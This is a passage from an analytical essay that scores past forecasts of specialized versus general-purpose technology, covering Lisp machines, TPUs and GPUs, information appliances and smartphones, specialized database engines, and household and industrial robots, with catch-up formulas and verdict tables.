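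The engineers built the machines, the largest with 512 processors. But hardly anyone outside the project wanted a separate computer for logic programs, and ordinary workstations had become fast enough to run them. The follow-up project produced a version of its programming language for standard Unix computers. The choice of hardware was again only part of the problem, because logic programming never delivered, on any machine, the broad intelligence that the planners hoped for.

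### Deriving the catch-up time

Suppose a specialized machine starts out *s* times as good as a general one and then stands still, while the general one improves by a fraction *g* each year. After *t* years the general machine is (1 + *g*)<sup>*t*</sup> times as good as it was at the start. It draws level when that number equals *s*, so the catch-up time is

*t* = ln(*s*) / ln(1 + *g*)

How long a special-purpose machine stays ahead depends much more on how fast general machines improve than on the size of its lead. A tenfold lead lasts about 5.7 years if general machines improve by 50% a year, and about 47 years if they improve by 5%. At 50% a year, even a hundredfold lead is gone after 11.4 years.

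The speed of a single general-purpose processor rose by about 50% a year from the mid-1980s to the early 2000s. At that rate, with Moon's figures of 1.75 to 3.9 for *s*, a Lisp machine that did not get faster would have kept its lead for 1.4 to 3.4 years. Symbolics took longer than that to release some of its new models.

Specialized machines usually improve too. If theirs improve by a fraction *h* a year, the formula becomes

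*t* = ln(*s*) / [ln(1 + *g*) − ln(1 + *h*)]

If a special-purpose machine starts with a tenfold lead, *g* is 50% and *h* is 30%, general-purpose machines take about 16 years to catch up. They never catch up if *h* is at least as large as *g*.

Moon expected something close to that last case, with Lisp hardware improving as fast as ordinary hardware but two years behind it. At 50% improvement a year, a two-year delay is a factor of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. Dividing Moon's 1.75 and 3.9 by this gives 0.8 and 1.7. So by his own numbers, a Lisp machine in 1987 was between slightly slower and moderately faster than the best ordinary computer, and it usually cost much more. Its software was almost the only reason to buy one, and Lucid and others were already copying the most important part of that software.

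### Thompson and Spanuth's production threshold

The catch-up formula omits the cost of designing a chip. Thompson and Spanuth (2019), in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, included this cost in a model they first circulated in November 2018. In the model, a customer can spend a given sum on one specialized chip and keep it, or spend the same sum over several years on a series of general processors, each better than the last. The specialized chip is the better purchase if it does more work over the whole period, so it can be worth buying even if the general processors overtake it before the period ends.

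A simplified version shows how the numbers behave. Let *T* be the number of years for which the price of one specialized chip would pay for up-to-date general processors. Over that time the specialized chip does *s* × *T* units of work, counting one unit as a year's work by the general processor of the first year. The improving general processors do [(1 + *g*)<sup>*T*</sup> − 1] / ln(1 + *g*) units. Setting the two equal gives the speed-up at which specialization starts to pay:

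*s* = [(1 + *g*)<sup>*T*</sup> − 1] / [*T* × ln(1 + *g*)]

A larger market makes each chip cheaper, which shortens *T* and so lowers the speed-up needed. Developing a custom chip cost $30 million to $80 million, according to The Next Platform's *The Era of General Purpose Computers is Ending*. Spread over 83,000 chips, that adds about $360 to $960 to the price of each one, but over a million chips it adds only $30 to $80.

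Thompson and Spanuth calculated that, for an application that needs about 83,000 processors, a specialized chip had to be 100 times as fast as a general-purpose one to be worthwhile in 2000–2004, but only twice as fast in 2008–2013. The simplified formula gives the same two results if *T* is about 16.5 years. The yearly improvements below are official US estimates of processor performance per dollar.

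| Period | Yearly improvement of general processors | Years to erase a tenfold lead | Speed-up needed at 83,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2004 | 48% | 5.9 | 100 |
| 2004–2008 | 29% | 9.0 | about 16 (simplified formula) |
| 2008–2013 | 8% | 29.9 | 2 |

The last row depends heavily on the 8% figure. The economists David Byrne, Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel had already argued in 2015 that the official index understated progress. Intel had stopped cutting the prices of its older chips when new ones came out, and the index relied on those cuts to detect improvement. If they are right, the threshold in 2008–2013 was well above two. But there is little doubt about the direction of the change, because growth in the speed of a single processor, which doesn't depend on prices, also slowed sharply.

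Rewriting software raises the threshold further. Thompson and Spanuth put the cost of rewriting programs for a specialized chip at $11 per line. A company that has paid for this has a reason to stay with the new chip even if general processors speed up again.

They therefore forecast that computing would split. Applications with large markets and suitable calculations, especially deep learning (the training and use of large neural networks), would get specialized chips and move into a "fast lane". The rest would stay on general processors, which would improve more and more slowly as they lost customers and investment. Climate modeling, for example, seemed too small a market to pay for its own chip.

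The first half of this forecast has come true, but the second half looks doubtful so far. AMD's largest server processor had 32 cores (separate processing units on one chip) in 2017 and 192 in 2024, a large gain for any program that can divide its work among them. As Thompson and Spanuth expected, it also helps that small research groups can rent specialized chips by the hour.

### Hennessy and Patterson's forecast

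John Hennessy, who had helped put Lisp on a general processor in the 1980s, was arguing for specialized chips by the late 2010s, mainly because improvement in general processors had slowed. His slides from a 2020 talk list the causes of the slowdown (Hennessy, 2020). For decades, transistors had used less power as they shrank, so engineers could fit more of them on a chip and run them faster without overheating it. This pattern, called Dennard scaling, broke down in the mid-2000s. Manufacturers turned to multiple cores, but these help only with work that can be divided. If a tenth of a program has to run in sequence, 32 cores make it about 7.8 times as fast, and no number of cores can make it more than ten times as fast.

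In a 2018 lecture and a 2019 article, Hennessy and David Patterson, who shared the 2017 Turing Award, predicted "a Cambrian explosion of novel computer architectures" over the next decade. They expected most further gains to come from domain-specific architectures, meaning chips designed for one class of calculations. Neither was neutral, since Hennessy chaired Google's parent company and Patterson worked on Google's AI chips.

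Special-purpose chips do best on work that splits into many parallel operations, follows a regular pattern, rarely needs data from distant memory and tolerates low precision. Neural network computation has all of these properties. Most of it is matrix multiplication, and the networks usually give nearly the same answers when the chip rounds the numbers heavily.

### The first TPU

Google began using its Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) in its data centers in 2015. The first version could run neural networks but not train them. It had a grid of 256 by 256 small multipliers at its center. The chip loaded a network's parameters into the grid and streamed the input through it, and each multiplier passed its numbers directly to its neighbors. One number fetched from memory therefore took part in up to 256 multiplications. An ordinary processor uses much of its energy to fetch data and interpret instructions,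 and the TPU avoided most of that work.

Norman Jouppi and colleagues at Google reported in 2017 that the TPU ran the company's neural networks on average 15 to 30 times as fast as a contemporary Intel server processor or Nvidia GPU, with 30 to 80 times the performance per watt. General-purpose processors would have taken about seven to nine years to catch up in speed if they improved 48% a year, and 35 to 44 years at 8%.

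GPUs were improving much faster. Nvidia replied within days that its newer P40 did twice as much of this work per second as the TPU, though the P40 could draw more than three times the power. Nvidia had caught up partly by making its GPUs more specialized. The P40 had fast instructions for 8-bit arithmetic, which graphics rarely needs, and the next generation had separate circuits for multiplying small matrices.

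### Is a GPU specialized?

Nvidia and others originally designed graphics processing units (GPUs) to compute the colors of millions of pixels at once for video games. Since 2007, programmers have used Nvidia's CUDA system to run other calculations on the company's GPUs, including simulations of proteins, weather and financial markets. A GPU would run an operating system very poorly, because it is fast only when thousands of small calculations follow the same steps.

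A GPU is more specialized than an Intel processor but more general than a TPU. The Next Platform calls it "semi-specialized". How GPUs are classified affects how forecasts score, because GPUs still did most of the world's AI computing in 2026. Hennessy and Patterson listed GPUs among their domain-specific architectures, and Thompson and Spanuth counted supercomputers with GPUs as specialized. It is fairest to score each forecast by its own definition, and on that basis both have done very well in AI. A 2018 forecast that chips made only for neural networks would displace GPUs would have been wrong so far.

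Those narrower chips have nevertheless become a large business. Google trains its Gemini models on TPUs, and Amazon has its own AI chip, Trainium. In October 2025 Anthropic announced that it would use up to a million TPUs, alongside Trainium chips and Nvidia GPUs. OpenAI agreed the same month to develop its own chip with Broadcom. Orders of this size are far above Thompson and Spanuth's threshold. Even if designing a modern AI chip cost $500 million, spreading that over a million chips would add only $500 to the price of each, and Nvidia's best GPUs sell for tens of thousands of dollars. Smaller buyers mostly stay with Nvidia, whose software they already know.

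### Narrow chips and broad models

Specialized chips made general AI models practical to train. In 2012 a neural network trained on two GPUs sold for video games won a major image recognition contest. Thompson and Spanuth write that neural networks had not been competitive at the task before such hardware. Training GPT-3 later took about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> arithmetic operations. One Nvidia GPU of the time, running at a realistic 28 trillion operations a second, would have needed about 350 years, so a few thousand of them could finish in weeks. A server processor running at one trillion operations a second would have needed about 10,000 years.

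Forecasts that specialized hardware would win and forecasts that general models would win both came true in the same data centers, because the chips specialize in matrix multiplication, which serves translation, chess and protein folding equally well. This specialization also kept the TPU useful as AI changed. Google designed the first version before the invention of the transformer, the network design behind GPT-3, but transformers also consist mostly of matrix multiplication. Lisp machines, by contrast, depended on a particular style of programming and lost most of their purpose when that style went out of fashion.

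Sara Hooker, then at Google, argued in 2020 that some research ideas succeed because they suit the available chips, and called this the "hardware lottery". A kind of AI that needs irregular calculations might look unpromising today only because it runs poorly on GPUs.

### Verdicts

All of these forecasts are at the level of the product, which here means a computer or chip.

| Author and date | Claim | Horizon | Measure | Verdict, December 2026 |
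|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creeger, 1983 | Traditional computers cannot make Lisp an efficient commercial tool | None | Whether ordinary computers run Lisp well enough for commercial work | Held for a time, until the late 1980s |
| Fifth Generation planners, 1982 | Parallel machines for logic programming will take over from conventional computers | The 1990s | Adoption outside the project | Failed |
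| Moon, 1987 | Lisp machines will stay about two years behind in hardware and two years ahead in software | "Always" | Processor speed and price; quality of software | Held for a time |
| Hennessy and Patterson, 2018–2019 | Most further gains will come from domain-specific chips | About 2029 | Source of gains in speed and efficiency | Still open; already true for AI if GPUs count |
| Thompson and Spanuth, 2018 | Large applications will move to specialized chips, and the rest will be stuck with slowly improving general ones | None | Share of computing on specialized chips; progress of general processors | First half held; second half still open |

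## Single-purpose devices and databases, 1998 to 2026

General-purpose computers drove Lisp machines out of the market mainly by getting faster and cheaper. In 1998 Donald Norman, a cognitive psychologist who had been an executive at Apple and Hewlett-Packard, argued that the personal computer was hard to use because it did too many things, and that faster processors wouldn't fix this. He expected simple devices, each for one activity, to replace it. In 2005 two database researchers made a similar forecast about business software, based on speed rather than ease of use.

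Most of Norman's devices lost to the smartphone, a general-purpose computer. The database forecast was more accurate, because specialized engines took over data analysis, one large part of the market, and still dominate it.

### Norman's information appliances

In *The invisible computer*, Norman (1998) proposed "information appliances", devices so well suited to one task that people would stop noticing the computer inside. His model was the kind of car computer that multiplies the remaining fuel by the car's recent mileage and displays an estimate of how far the driver can go. The driver never has to install, update or restart it.

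In the book's chapter *What's Wrong with the PC?*, Norman (1998) argues that a machine that does every task has to compromise on its shape, controls and display, so it does each task adequately but none very well. Norman liked his Swiss Army knife in the wilderness, but at home he preferred a real screwdriver and a real corkscrew. A program for everyone also needs features for everyone, although each person uses only a few. And a software company can't sell more to customers who are happy with last year's version, so it keeps adding features. Microsoft Word had 311 commands in 1992 and 1,033 in 1997.

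Norman had first tried to solve the problem with software. At Apple, he and a small group designed "activity-based computing", which would gather the documents and tools for one activity, such as household banking, into a single workspace and hide everything else. After an interruption, the user would find the workspace exactly as before. Apple never turned it into a product. Norman considered it second best to separate devices, because every activity would still go through the same screen, keyboard and mouse. A separate banking device could have its own check printer, and after an interruption its owner would just pick it up again.

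The book is partly a forecast and partly a recommendation, and it gives no date for the forecast. Norman also warned that the PC had a "deadly gravity well" that could pull in anyone trying to leave it.

### Odlyzko's objection

In *The visible problems of the invisible computer*, Andrew Odlyzko (1999) assessed three claims in the forecast separately. He said information appliances would multiply, since the average middle-class American household already had about 40 microprocessors, in microwave ovens, cameras and the like. He said they would not end the frustrations of the PC, and that the dominance of the PC and Microsoft might end.

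Odlyzko's skepticism about single-purpose devices rested on the difficulty of making them work together. Each might be a delight by itself, he argued, but a house could soon contain 400 of them, all exchanging data. He retold a story about Bill Joy of Sun Microsystems, an advocate of such devices, who tried to print a paper for a reporter from a wireless laptop. Nothing came out, and Joy concluded that his printer at home, across town, had probably printed it.

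Odlyzko also thought Norman had overlooked the value of flexibility. Norman's favorite precedent was the radio, which was hard to operate when only enthusiasts used it and became something anyone could switch on. But people knew what they wanted from a radio, and they couldn't know in advance what they would want from a computer. The PC succeeded because of spreadsheets and desktop publishing, which its designers had not planned for. Mosaic, the first popular web browser, spread quickly because millions of people already owned a machine that could run it. The maker of a single-purpose browsing device would first have had to sell each of them new hardware.

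Companies soon tried to sell single-purpose devices. Hackaday's *Alexa, Remind Me of the First Time Your Product Category Failed* (2019) describes the Internet appliances of 1999 to 2001, all of which failed "spectacularly". This is only weak evidence against Norman's forecast, because many of the products were poor and the dot-com crash would have hurt good ones too.

### What the smartphone replaced

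Digital cameras, portable music players and car navigation units were much better examples of what Norman had in mind, and they sold well in the early 2000s. In the decade after Apple released the iPhone in 2007, smartphones took over most everyday photography, music and navigation. Apple stopped making its music player, the iPod, in 2022.

Shared parts explain much of this. Suppose a screen, battery, processor and case together cost $60, and the parts specific to a camera, a music player or a navigation unit add $10 per device. Three separate devices cost $210 to build (3 × $70), while one device that does all three jobs costs $90 ($60 + 3 × $10). For someone buying a phone anyway, each extra function adds only $10, and there is nothing more to carry or charge. A dedicated device has to be better by enough to justify the added cost and inconvenience, and separate cameras didn't meet that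 standard for most snapshots.

Touchscreens also weakened Norman's argument about controls. A PC program was limited to a keyboard and mouse, but a phone can display piano keys for one program and a map for the next.

Most of the devices that survived have hardware that would make a phone worse. Photographers still buy cameras with large lenses, which don't fit in a pocket. E-readers have screens that are comfortable in sunlight and use very little power, but are too slow for video. A fitness watch has to touch the skin. Smart speakers are a less clear case, since a phone can also answer spoken questions, though less easily from across a kitchen. Hackaday compared smart speakers to the failed appliances of 2001, but the speakers have already lasted much longer.

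### Whether apps count

A defender of Norman could answer that the smartphone is only a container for the apps people use, most of which do one job. An app for bus times fills the whole screen and usually reopens where its user left off. That is close to what Norman's group at Apple wanted, and it suggests he was right about what people find easy to use.

Norman's forecast was still wrong, because he had considered specialized software of this kind, judged it inferior and predicted separate devices instead. The phone as a whole also has the faults he complained about, including settings, updates and thousands of features that any one owner never uses. Like the hospital assistant at Vanderbilt, an app is a specialized product built on a general-purpose one. The PC lost its dominance, as the advocates of appliances expected, but to the phone, which is another general-purpose machine.

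### The forecast about databases

A relational database stores information in tables, which users query in a standard language, SQL. Its engine is the part that stores the data and runs the queries. From the early 1980s, each big vendor sold a single engine for all purposes. A second engine would have raised maintenance costs, confused the sales staff, and required customers' programs to work with both.

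In *One Size Fits All* (2005), Michael Stonebraker and Uğur Çetintemel called using one database engine for every application "an idea whose time has come and gone". They forecast that the market would "fracture into a collection of independent database engines", some of them behind a shared SQL front end. Stonebraker had helped found the field he was criticizing, having led the work on Ingres, one of the first relational databases. Both men also had ties to StreamBase, which sold a specialized engine.

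The vendors had designed their engines for transactions, such as recording a sale. By the 1990s companies also wanted to analyze years of sales at once, and they copied the records into a separate database, called a data warehouse, so that analysts wouldn't slow down the tills. The two jobs favor different ways of arranging data on a disk. Take a table of four orders:

| Order | Customer | City | Amount |
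|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | Lima | 20 |
| 2 | Ben | Oslo | 35 |
| 3 | Chen | Lima | 15 |
| 4 | Dora | Rome | 30 |

A row store writes the table one order at a time: 1, Ana, Lima, 20, then 2, Ben, Oslo, 35, and so on. A column store writes all the order numbers, then all the customers, then the cities and the amounts. To add up the amounts, the row store reads all 16 values, while the column store reads only the four amounts. To record a fifth order, the row store writes four values side by side, while the column store writes them in four different places.

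Columns are also easier to compress, because neighboring values resemble each other. A U.S. state's two-letter abbreviation takes up 16 bits, but six bits are enough to tell 50 states apart.

*One Size Fits All?* (2007), by Stonebraker, Bear and colleagues, describes a real 600-gigabyte collection of telephone call records with 212 columns. One typical query needed only seven of those columns, or about 20 gigabytes of data. Because the column store compressed the data by a factor of ten, it read only about two gigabytes, while the rival system read all 600.

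### How good the benchmarks were

The 2005 paper's main test came from a mutual fund company that wanted an alert whenever stock prices arrived late. A conventional database stores each message first and searches afterward. StreamBase's engine keeps the queries in memory and checks each message against them as it arrives. It does this within one program, which avoids the overhead of passing data between two. The 2007 paper added more tests. One cell in the table below has two results, one from an ordinary version and one from a version that bypassed nearly all of the database's own functions.

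| Test | Specialized engine | Relational row store | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late stock prices (2005) | 160,000 messages a second | 900 | 178 |
| Prices adjusted for stock splits (2007) | 333,000 messages a second | 12,640 or 38,000 | 26 or 9 |
| Earliest of several price feeds (2007) | 281,000 messages a second | 11,790 or 51,700 | 24 or 5 |
| Call records, one query (2007) | 2.2 seconds | about 300 seconds | 136 |
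| Simplified industry test, average query (2007) | 0.4 seconds | 2.9 seconds | 7 |

The largest performance ratios come from the least even comparisons. In the 2005 test, StreamBase's own engineers wrote the relational version. In the call-records test, the rival used neither compression nor indexes, although it ran on a $300,000 machine against a $2,500 one. In the industry test, where an expert tuned the row store and both engines had the same precomputed tables, the column store was about seven times as fast.

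A sevenfold lead falls short of the standard set by Stonebraker and colleagues, who wrote that a new engine needs at least a tenfold lead because a customer who wants a two- or threefold improvement can wait a year or two for better hardware. This reasoning resembles the catch-up formula for chips, but both database engines run on the same computers, so new hardware doesn't shrink the lead. It may still make the slower engine fast enough for the customer's job.

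*Three bold assertions by Mike Stonebraker* (2007), a post on the trade blog DBMS2, responded to similar claims. It agreed that different jobs call for different databases but expressed doubt that Vertica, the column store in these tests, was 50 times as fast as its row-based rivals. It suggested that some of the figures compared an expertly tuned future release with a competitor's existing product.

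### Which engines lasted

The 2005 forecast succeeded most clearly in data warehouses, where even a sevenfold lead was enough for column stores to replace row stores. Stonebraker and Pavlo report in *What Goes Around Comes Around... And Around* (2024) that every vendor active in that market had switched from rows to columns over the previous two decades. Newer column stores, such as Snowflake and Google's BigQuery, also entered the market.

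Other specialized databases fared worse. Hadoop, an open-source copy of a system Google built to process its web crawl, attracted a lot of corporate money around 2010. Its market then collapsed, and Google announced in 2014 that it had abandoned the original. Document databases such as MongoDB store each record as nested text in the JSON format. Their makers first advertised the absence of SQL and strict transactions, then added both when customers asked for them. The SQL standard gained JSON support in 2016. Graph databases, which store networks such as friendships, lost part of their advantage when the SQL standard added graph queries in 2023. In one test, DuckDB, a relational column store, ran such queries up to ten times as fast as a leading graph database.

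Specialized engines still have part of the text search market. Stonebraker and Pavlo judge that relational databases now search text about as well as these engines, but often with clumsier commands. Scientists in fields such as genomics also still use array databases, because relational databases handle large grids of measurements badly.

In 2005, Stonebraker forecast that database engines would become more specialized. In a survey with Joseph Hellerstein that year, he also expected the relational model to outlast its challengers, including databases for XML, an older format for nested documents. Both forecasts have held up well. Engines became more specialized, while the tables and the query language stayed general. Snowflake's engine works very differently from a bank's transaction system, but an analyst can query both in SQL.

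### PostgreSQL and vector search

PostgreSQL, a free relational database, descends from a project that Stonebraker started in the 1980s as a successor to Ingres. One aim of the project was to let users add new types of data. Programmers can now install extensions, such as PostGIS for maps and locations, that add data types and indexes without changing the core program.

Developers increasingly choose PostgreSQL. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 55.6% of respondents used it, up from 48.7% a year earlier and about 15 points ahead of MySQL, according to Pulse's *Everyone Uses Postgres but Why*. PostgreSQL also ranked first in a survey of 24,534 developers by the software company JetBrains, according to Vonng's *PG vs MySQL 2026* (2026). Datadog's *State of Postgres* (2026) reports that 60% of the monitoring company's customers ran it in production in May 2026, up from 54% in July 2024.

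Rankings depend on the measure, however. DB-Engines, which uses signals such as online mentions and job advertisements, ranked Oracle first and PostgreSQL fourth of 429 databases in January 2026, according to Linuxiac's *Oracle, MySQL, and SQL Server Remain the World's Most Popular Databases* (2026). None of these figures shows that PostgreSQL is replacing specialized engines in analytics, since a company can use PostgreSQL for orders and Snowflake for analysis and count as a user of both. Redgate (2026), a maker of database tools, noted that Snowflake and Databricks also did well in the first half of 2026.

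The latest function to move into general databases is vector search. An AI model converts a text or image into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, so that items with similar meanings get similar lists. To find documents about a heart attack, a program converts the question into a vector and looks for the nearest stored vectors, even if those documents use the term "myocardial infarction". Comparing the question with every document would be slow, so the database builds an index that finds close matches quickly but occasionally misses one.

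Companies such as Pinecone built separate databases for vector search. But after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, several relational database vendors added vector search in less than a year, whereas JSON support had taken them several years. Stonebraker and Pavlo say this was fast because it took little work, since most vendors could plug in an existing open-source library. They write that vector indexes "are a feature, not the foundation of a new system architecture", and they expected relational databases to make the specialized ones unnecessary soon.

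That forecast is still unresolved. Datadog found that use of pgvector, PostgreSQL's vector extension, grew 24% between December 2025 and May 2026. But fewer than 6% of organizations had any vector index in PostgreSQL. The data don't show how many of the others used a dedicated vector database and how many needed neither.

### Absorption and switching costs

An engineer can add a vector index to PostgreSQL without changing the rest of the program, much as a phone maker can add a small camera. Column storage, by contrast, changes the layout of whole tables and how the engine runs every query. Microsoft and Oracle added it to their general databases in the 2010s, but only by building something close to a second engine inside the same product. Stonebraker and Çetintemel had anticipated such products and dismissed the idea that each was a single system as a "marketing fiction". By their wording,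 these hybrids support the forecast, though a customer who bought one database and uses it for everything might reasonably disagree.

Column stores were also easy to adopt. Companies already kept their warehouse apart from the system that took orders, so they could replace the warehouse without touching that system, and if the warehouse failed, an analyst might just have to wait. New transaction engines had to replace the order system itself. In the early 2010s several firms sold fast ones, including VoltDB, which grew out of research by Stonebraker and others. Stonebraker and Pavlo admit that few companies switched, because their existing databases were good enough and a failed migration could stop them from taking orders at all.

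Switching costs keep existing systems in use, whether they are general or specialized. Many companies still run IMS, an IBM database from the 1960s, because moving off it is expensive and risky, but hardly anyone would choose it for a new project. A specialized system's survival is therefore weak evidence that it is still better. The choices made for new projects are better evidence, and many of these projects now start with PostgreSQL and add a separate engine only when they run into its limits. Even Databricks, whose main business is analytics, agreed in 2025 to pay about $1 billion for Neon, a PostgreSQL company.

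### Verdicts

All four forecasts are at the level of the product, meaning a device or a database engine.

| Author and date | Claim | Horizon | Measure | Verdict, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norman, 1998 | Simple devices for single activities will displace the PC | None | Which devices people use for everyday tasks | Failed for devices; held for software if apps count |
| Odlyzko, 1999 | Information appliances will multiply but won't end the frustrations of computing | None | Number of such devices; ease of use of the whole system | First half held; second half probably held, but is hard to measure |
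| Stonebraker and Çetintemel, 2005 | The database market will split into specialized engines | None | Which engines companies use for each kind of work | Held for analytics; held only in part elsewhere |
| Stonebraker and Pavlo, 2024 | Relational databases will make vector databases unnecessary | "Soon" | Where companies run vector search | Still open |

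## Single-task and general-purpose robots, 1961 to 2026

Specialized systems have held their lead longer in robotics than in computers or software. A database company can add vector search with a software update, but a robot vacuum needs at least an arm, and probably years of engineering, before it can also wash dishes. The first industrial robot, however, began as a general-purpose machine.

In 1954 the American inventor George Devol applied for a patent on a programmable arm, which he described as more or less general-purpose. He and his business partner Joseph Engelberger named it the Unimate, from "universal automation". In 1961 General Motors began using one at a plant in New Jersey to lift hot metal parts out of a casting machine.

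Industrial robot arms are still general-purpose, but the installations built around them are usually specialized for one job. According to the International Federation of Robotics' *Focusing on High-End Precision Manufacturing to Explore New Pathways*, the international standard defines industrial robots as "reprogrammable multipurpose" manipulators. With a different tool and program, an arm that welds car doors could stack boxes. But a factory usually bolts the arm to the floor and builds fixtures that bring every part to the same spot, and engineers would have to rebuild much of that installation for a new job.

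### What customers bought

The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (September 2026) reports that factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025 and had 5 million in operation, more than twice as many as seven years earlier. China installed 354,000 of the new robots. Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) lists the main Chinese buyers as electronics firms (96,400), car makers (78,900) and the metal and machinery industry (78,700).

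For robots outside factories, the International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) gives sales from a sample of 238 suppliers. It doesn't scale them up to the whole industry, so the true totals are higher.

| Type of robot | Sold or installed in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Consumer robots, mostly for household chores | almost 34.2 million |
| Industrial robots | more than 600,000 |
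| Professional service robots | almost 250,000 |
| Transport and logistics robots (part of the previous row) | 117,500 |
| Surgical robots | 8,400 |
| Humanoids taller than 140 cm | about 7,000 |

The best-known household robot is the Roomba, a disc-shaped vacuum cleaner that the American company iRobot introduced in 2002. Early models had no map of the home and covered the floor by bouncing off furniture in semi-random directions. iRobot filed for bankruptcy in December 2025 after losing customers to cheaper robot vacuums, and it had no competition from general-purpose household robots.

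Amazon bought the warehouse robot maker Kiva Systems in 2012 and had more than a million robots by mid-2025. Kiva's machines slide under a set of shelves, lift it and carry it to a worker, who picks out the item. They drive in areas closed to people, on flat floors with markers to steer by. Amazon thus avoided two hard problems, getting robots to grasp arbitrary objects and to move through a crowd.

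### Moravec's universal robots

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, expected these narrow machines to be a stage toward general ones. *The Universal Robot* (1991) argued that a thousandfold increase in computing power over the next decade should make reptile-like machines possible, and compared their potential role in the physical world to that of personal computers in the world of data. *Rise of the Robots* (1999) forecast that "perhaps by 2010" there would be human-sized universal robots that owners could program for almost any simple chore. Moravec expected robots with human intelligence by 2040.

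He derived the dates from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. It detects edges and motion in about a million small regions of the image, roughly 10 times a second in each. From his own work on robot vision, Moravec knew that an efficient program needs at least 100 instructions for one such detection. Matching a retina therefore takes

1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions a second.

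The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as the retina's processing circuitry. Scaling up by weight gives 75 trillion instructions a second, which he rounded to 100 trillion. A universal robot would need only the computing power of a lizard's brain, 5 billion instructions a second.

Moravec also had a business plan. His laboratory would first sell a "navigation head", a ball of cameras that could turn existing forklifts and floor cleaners into robots. The income would help pay for small robot vacuums, then cleaning robots with arms, and eventually universal machines. Only about 10,000 mobile robots were working worldwide in 1999, because most followed wires under the floor or needed an expert to program each route. Customers sent back robots that got stuck in a corner or fell down the stairs after a month of perfect work. Moravec estimated that a robot had to run for six months without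 serious trouble before buyers would forgive a failure.

Moravec's forecast dates varied. In an interview from about the same time, Christopher's *Hans Moravec*, he expected specialized robots in many homes by 2008 and universal ones by 2018. *Robots*, a set of his slides from the early 2000s, gives 2015 for household robots with several programs and 2020 for universal robots.

The specialized half of the forecast came true, since iRobot had sold more than two million Roombas by 2008. The universal robots had not arrived by 2010, 2018 or 2020, although the computing power Moravec expected had. A good graphics processor of 2022 performs about 80 trillion arithmetic operations a second, close to his figure for a whole human brain, but robots that run on such chips still can't do most simple chores reliably. Moravec wrote that if his assumption about computing power was wrong, robots would lack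 some animal or human skills even after they had enough of it. His estimate may be part of the error, since brain tissue could do much more per gram than the retina comparison suggests. He was also confident that arms and other mechanisms adequate for manual work already existed, which many roboticists now dispute.

### Gates, the Stanford panel and Brooks

Other forecasters expected robots to stay narrow. Bill Gates, then chairman of Microsoft, wrote in Scientific American's *A Robot in Every Home* (2007) that robots would become so specialized and so common that people probably wouldn't call them robots. He expected most to look nothing like the humanoid C-3PO from *Star Wars*. He compared robotics with the computer industry of the mid-1970s, likening welding robots to mainframes. Every new robotics project started from scratch because robots had no common software. Microsoft was offering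 some, and Gates hoped it would do for robots what the company's BASIC language had done for home computers.

Gates forecast specialized robots even though his analogy, the personal computer, was a general-purpose machine that had replaced dedicated word processors. He imagined the PC as the general part of the system, doing the heavy computing over a wireless link, with the robots as its peripherals. Microsoft later gave up its robotics software, and robots do their computing on board or in data centers. His forecast about robots' shape and specialization has held up much better.

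*Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), a report from Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, came to a similar conclusion. Peter Stone and the other panel members expected special-purpose robots to deliver packages, clean offices and improve security over the next 15 years. They also expected technical limits and the cost of reliable machinery to restrict commercial robots to narrow uses "for the foreseeable future". Their reasons were more specific than those Lighthill gave in 1972, when he forecast that general robots would keep falling short.

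Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of iRobot and former head of MIT's AI laboratory, published dated predictions on January 1, 2018, and has scored them every year since. Most give the earliest year in which he thought something could happen. He expected dexterous robot hands to be generally available no earlier than 2030, and an affordable robot that could get around almost any American home no earlier than 2035. He expected a robot that helps old people with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, no earlier than 2028. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks declared this last prediction correct in mid-2026, about 18 months early, because nobody had convincingly demonstrated even one of the tasks. He is very likely right, but the prediction is still open until 2028. A "no earlier than" forecast is also fairly safe, because naming too early a year doesn't make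 it wrong, and Brooks now thinks some of his dates were far too optimistic.

### Contact, data, reliability and cost

When a robot handles objects, small errors in position produce large forces. Suppose a stiff arm pushes back with 100 newtons for every millimeter it is off target. If it reaches for a plate and goes one millimeter too low, it presses down with about the weight of a 10-kilogram object. At three millimeters, it may break the plate. In a factory, an engineer can prevent this by fixing the exact position of every part, but in a kitchen the robot has to sense the contact and adjust.

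In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), Brooks argued that companies such as Figure and Tesla were collecting the wrong data to teach robots dexterity. They planned to train humanoid robots mainly on video of people using their hands. But a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, and video records none of what they sense. In an experiment by the Swedish physiologist Roland Johansson, a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After her fingertips were numbed, she fumbled, dropped matches and took about four times as long.

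Brooks argued that learning from raw data beat hand-built knowledge in speech, vision and language after engineers in all three fields had found a good way to record and prepare the data. Speech recognizers, for example, break sound into frequency bands, a technique that grew out of research on telephones. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch, store it and play it back.

This is a good argument that touch data would help robots, but it doesn't show that they need it for most jobs. The woman with numb fingertips did light the match, though she could still feel forces in the rest of her hand. Brooks also accepts that robots have learned to fold towels from demonstrations without touch, because a towel tolerates errors of a centimeter or more. It is still unclear how much paid work is like folding towels and how much is like lighting a match. Brooks has a commercial interest in the answer,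 since his current company sells wheeled warehouse robots.

Training data of any kind is also scarce for robots. GPT-3 was trained on about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which would take a person around 15 million hours to read. The Californian company Physical Intelligence trained its 2024 robot model, π0, on about 10,000 hours of robot data, one of the largest collections at the time. The GPT-3 figure is about 1,500 times larger, though an hour of reading and an hour of robot motion aren't really comparable. The text was available on the web at almost no cost, while people had to produce most of the robot data by steering the machines by hand.

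Customers also expect much higher reliability than demonstrations suggest. A robot that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes a 20-step chore without a mistake only 82% of the time (0.99<sup>20</sup>). Moravec's six-month standard is far stricter. A robot that does one job a minute, eight hours a day and five days a week, makes about 62,000 attempts in six months. To fail only once, it has to succeed 99.998% of the time, whereas a 90% success rate would mean 48 failures a day.

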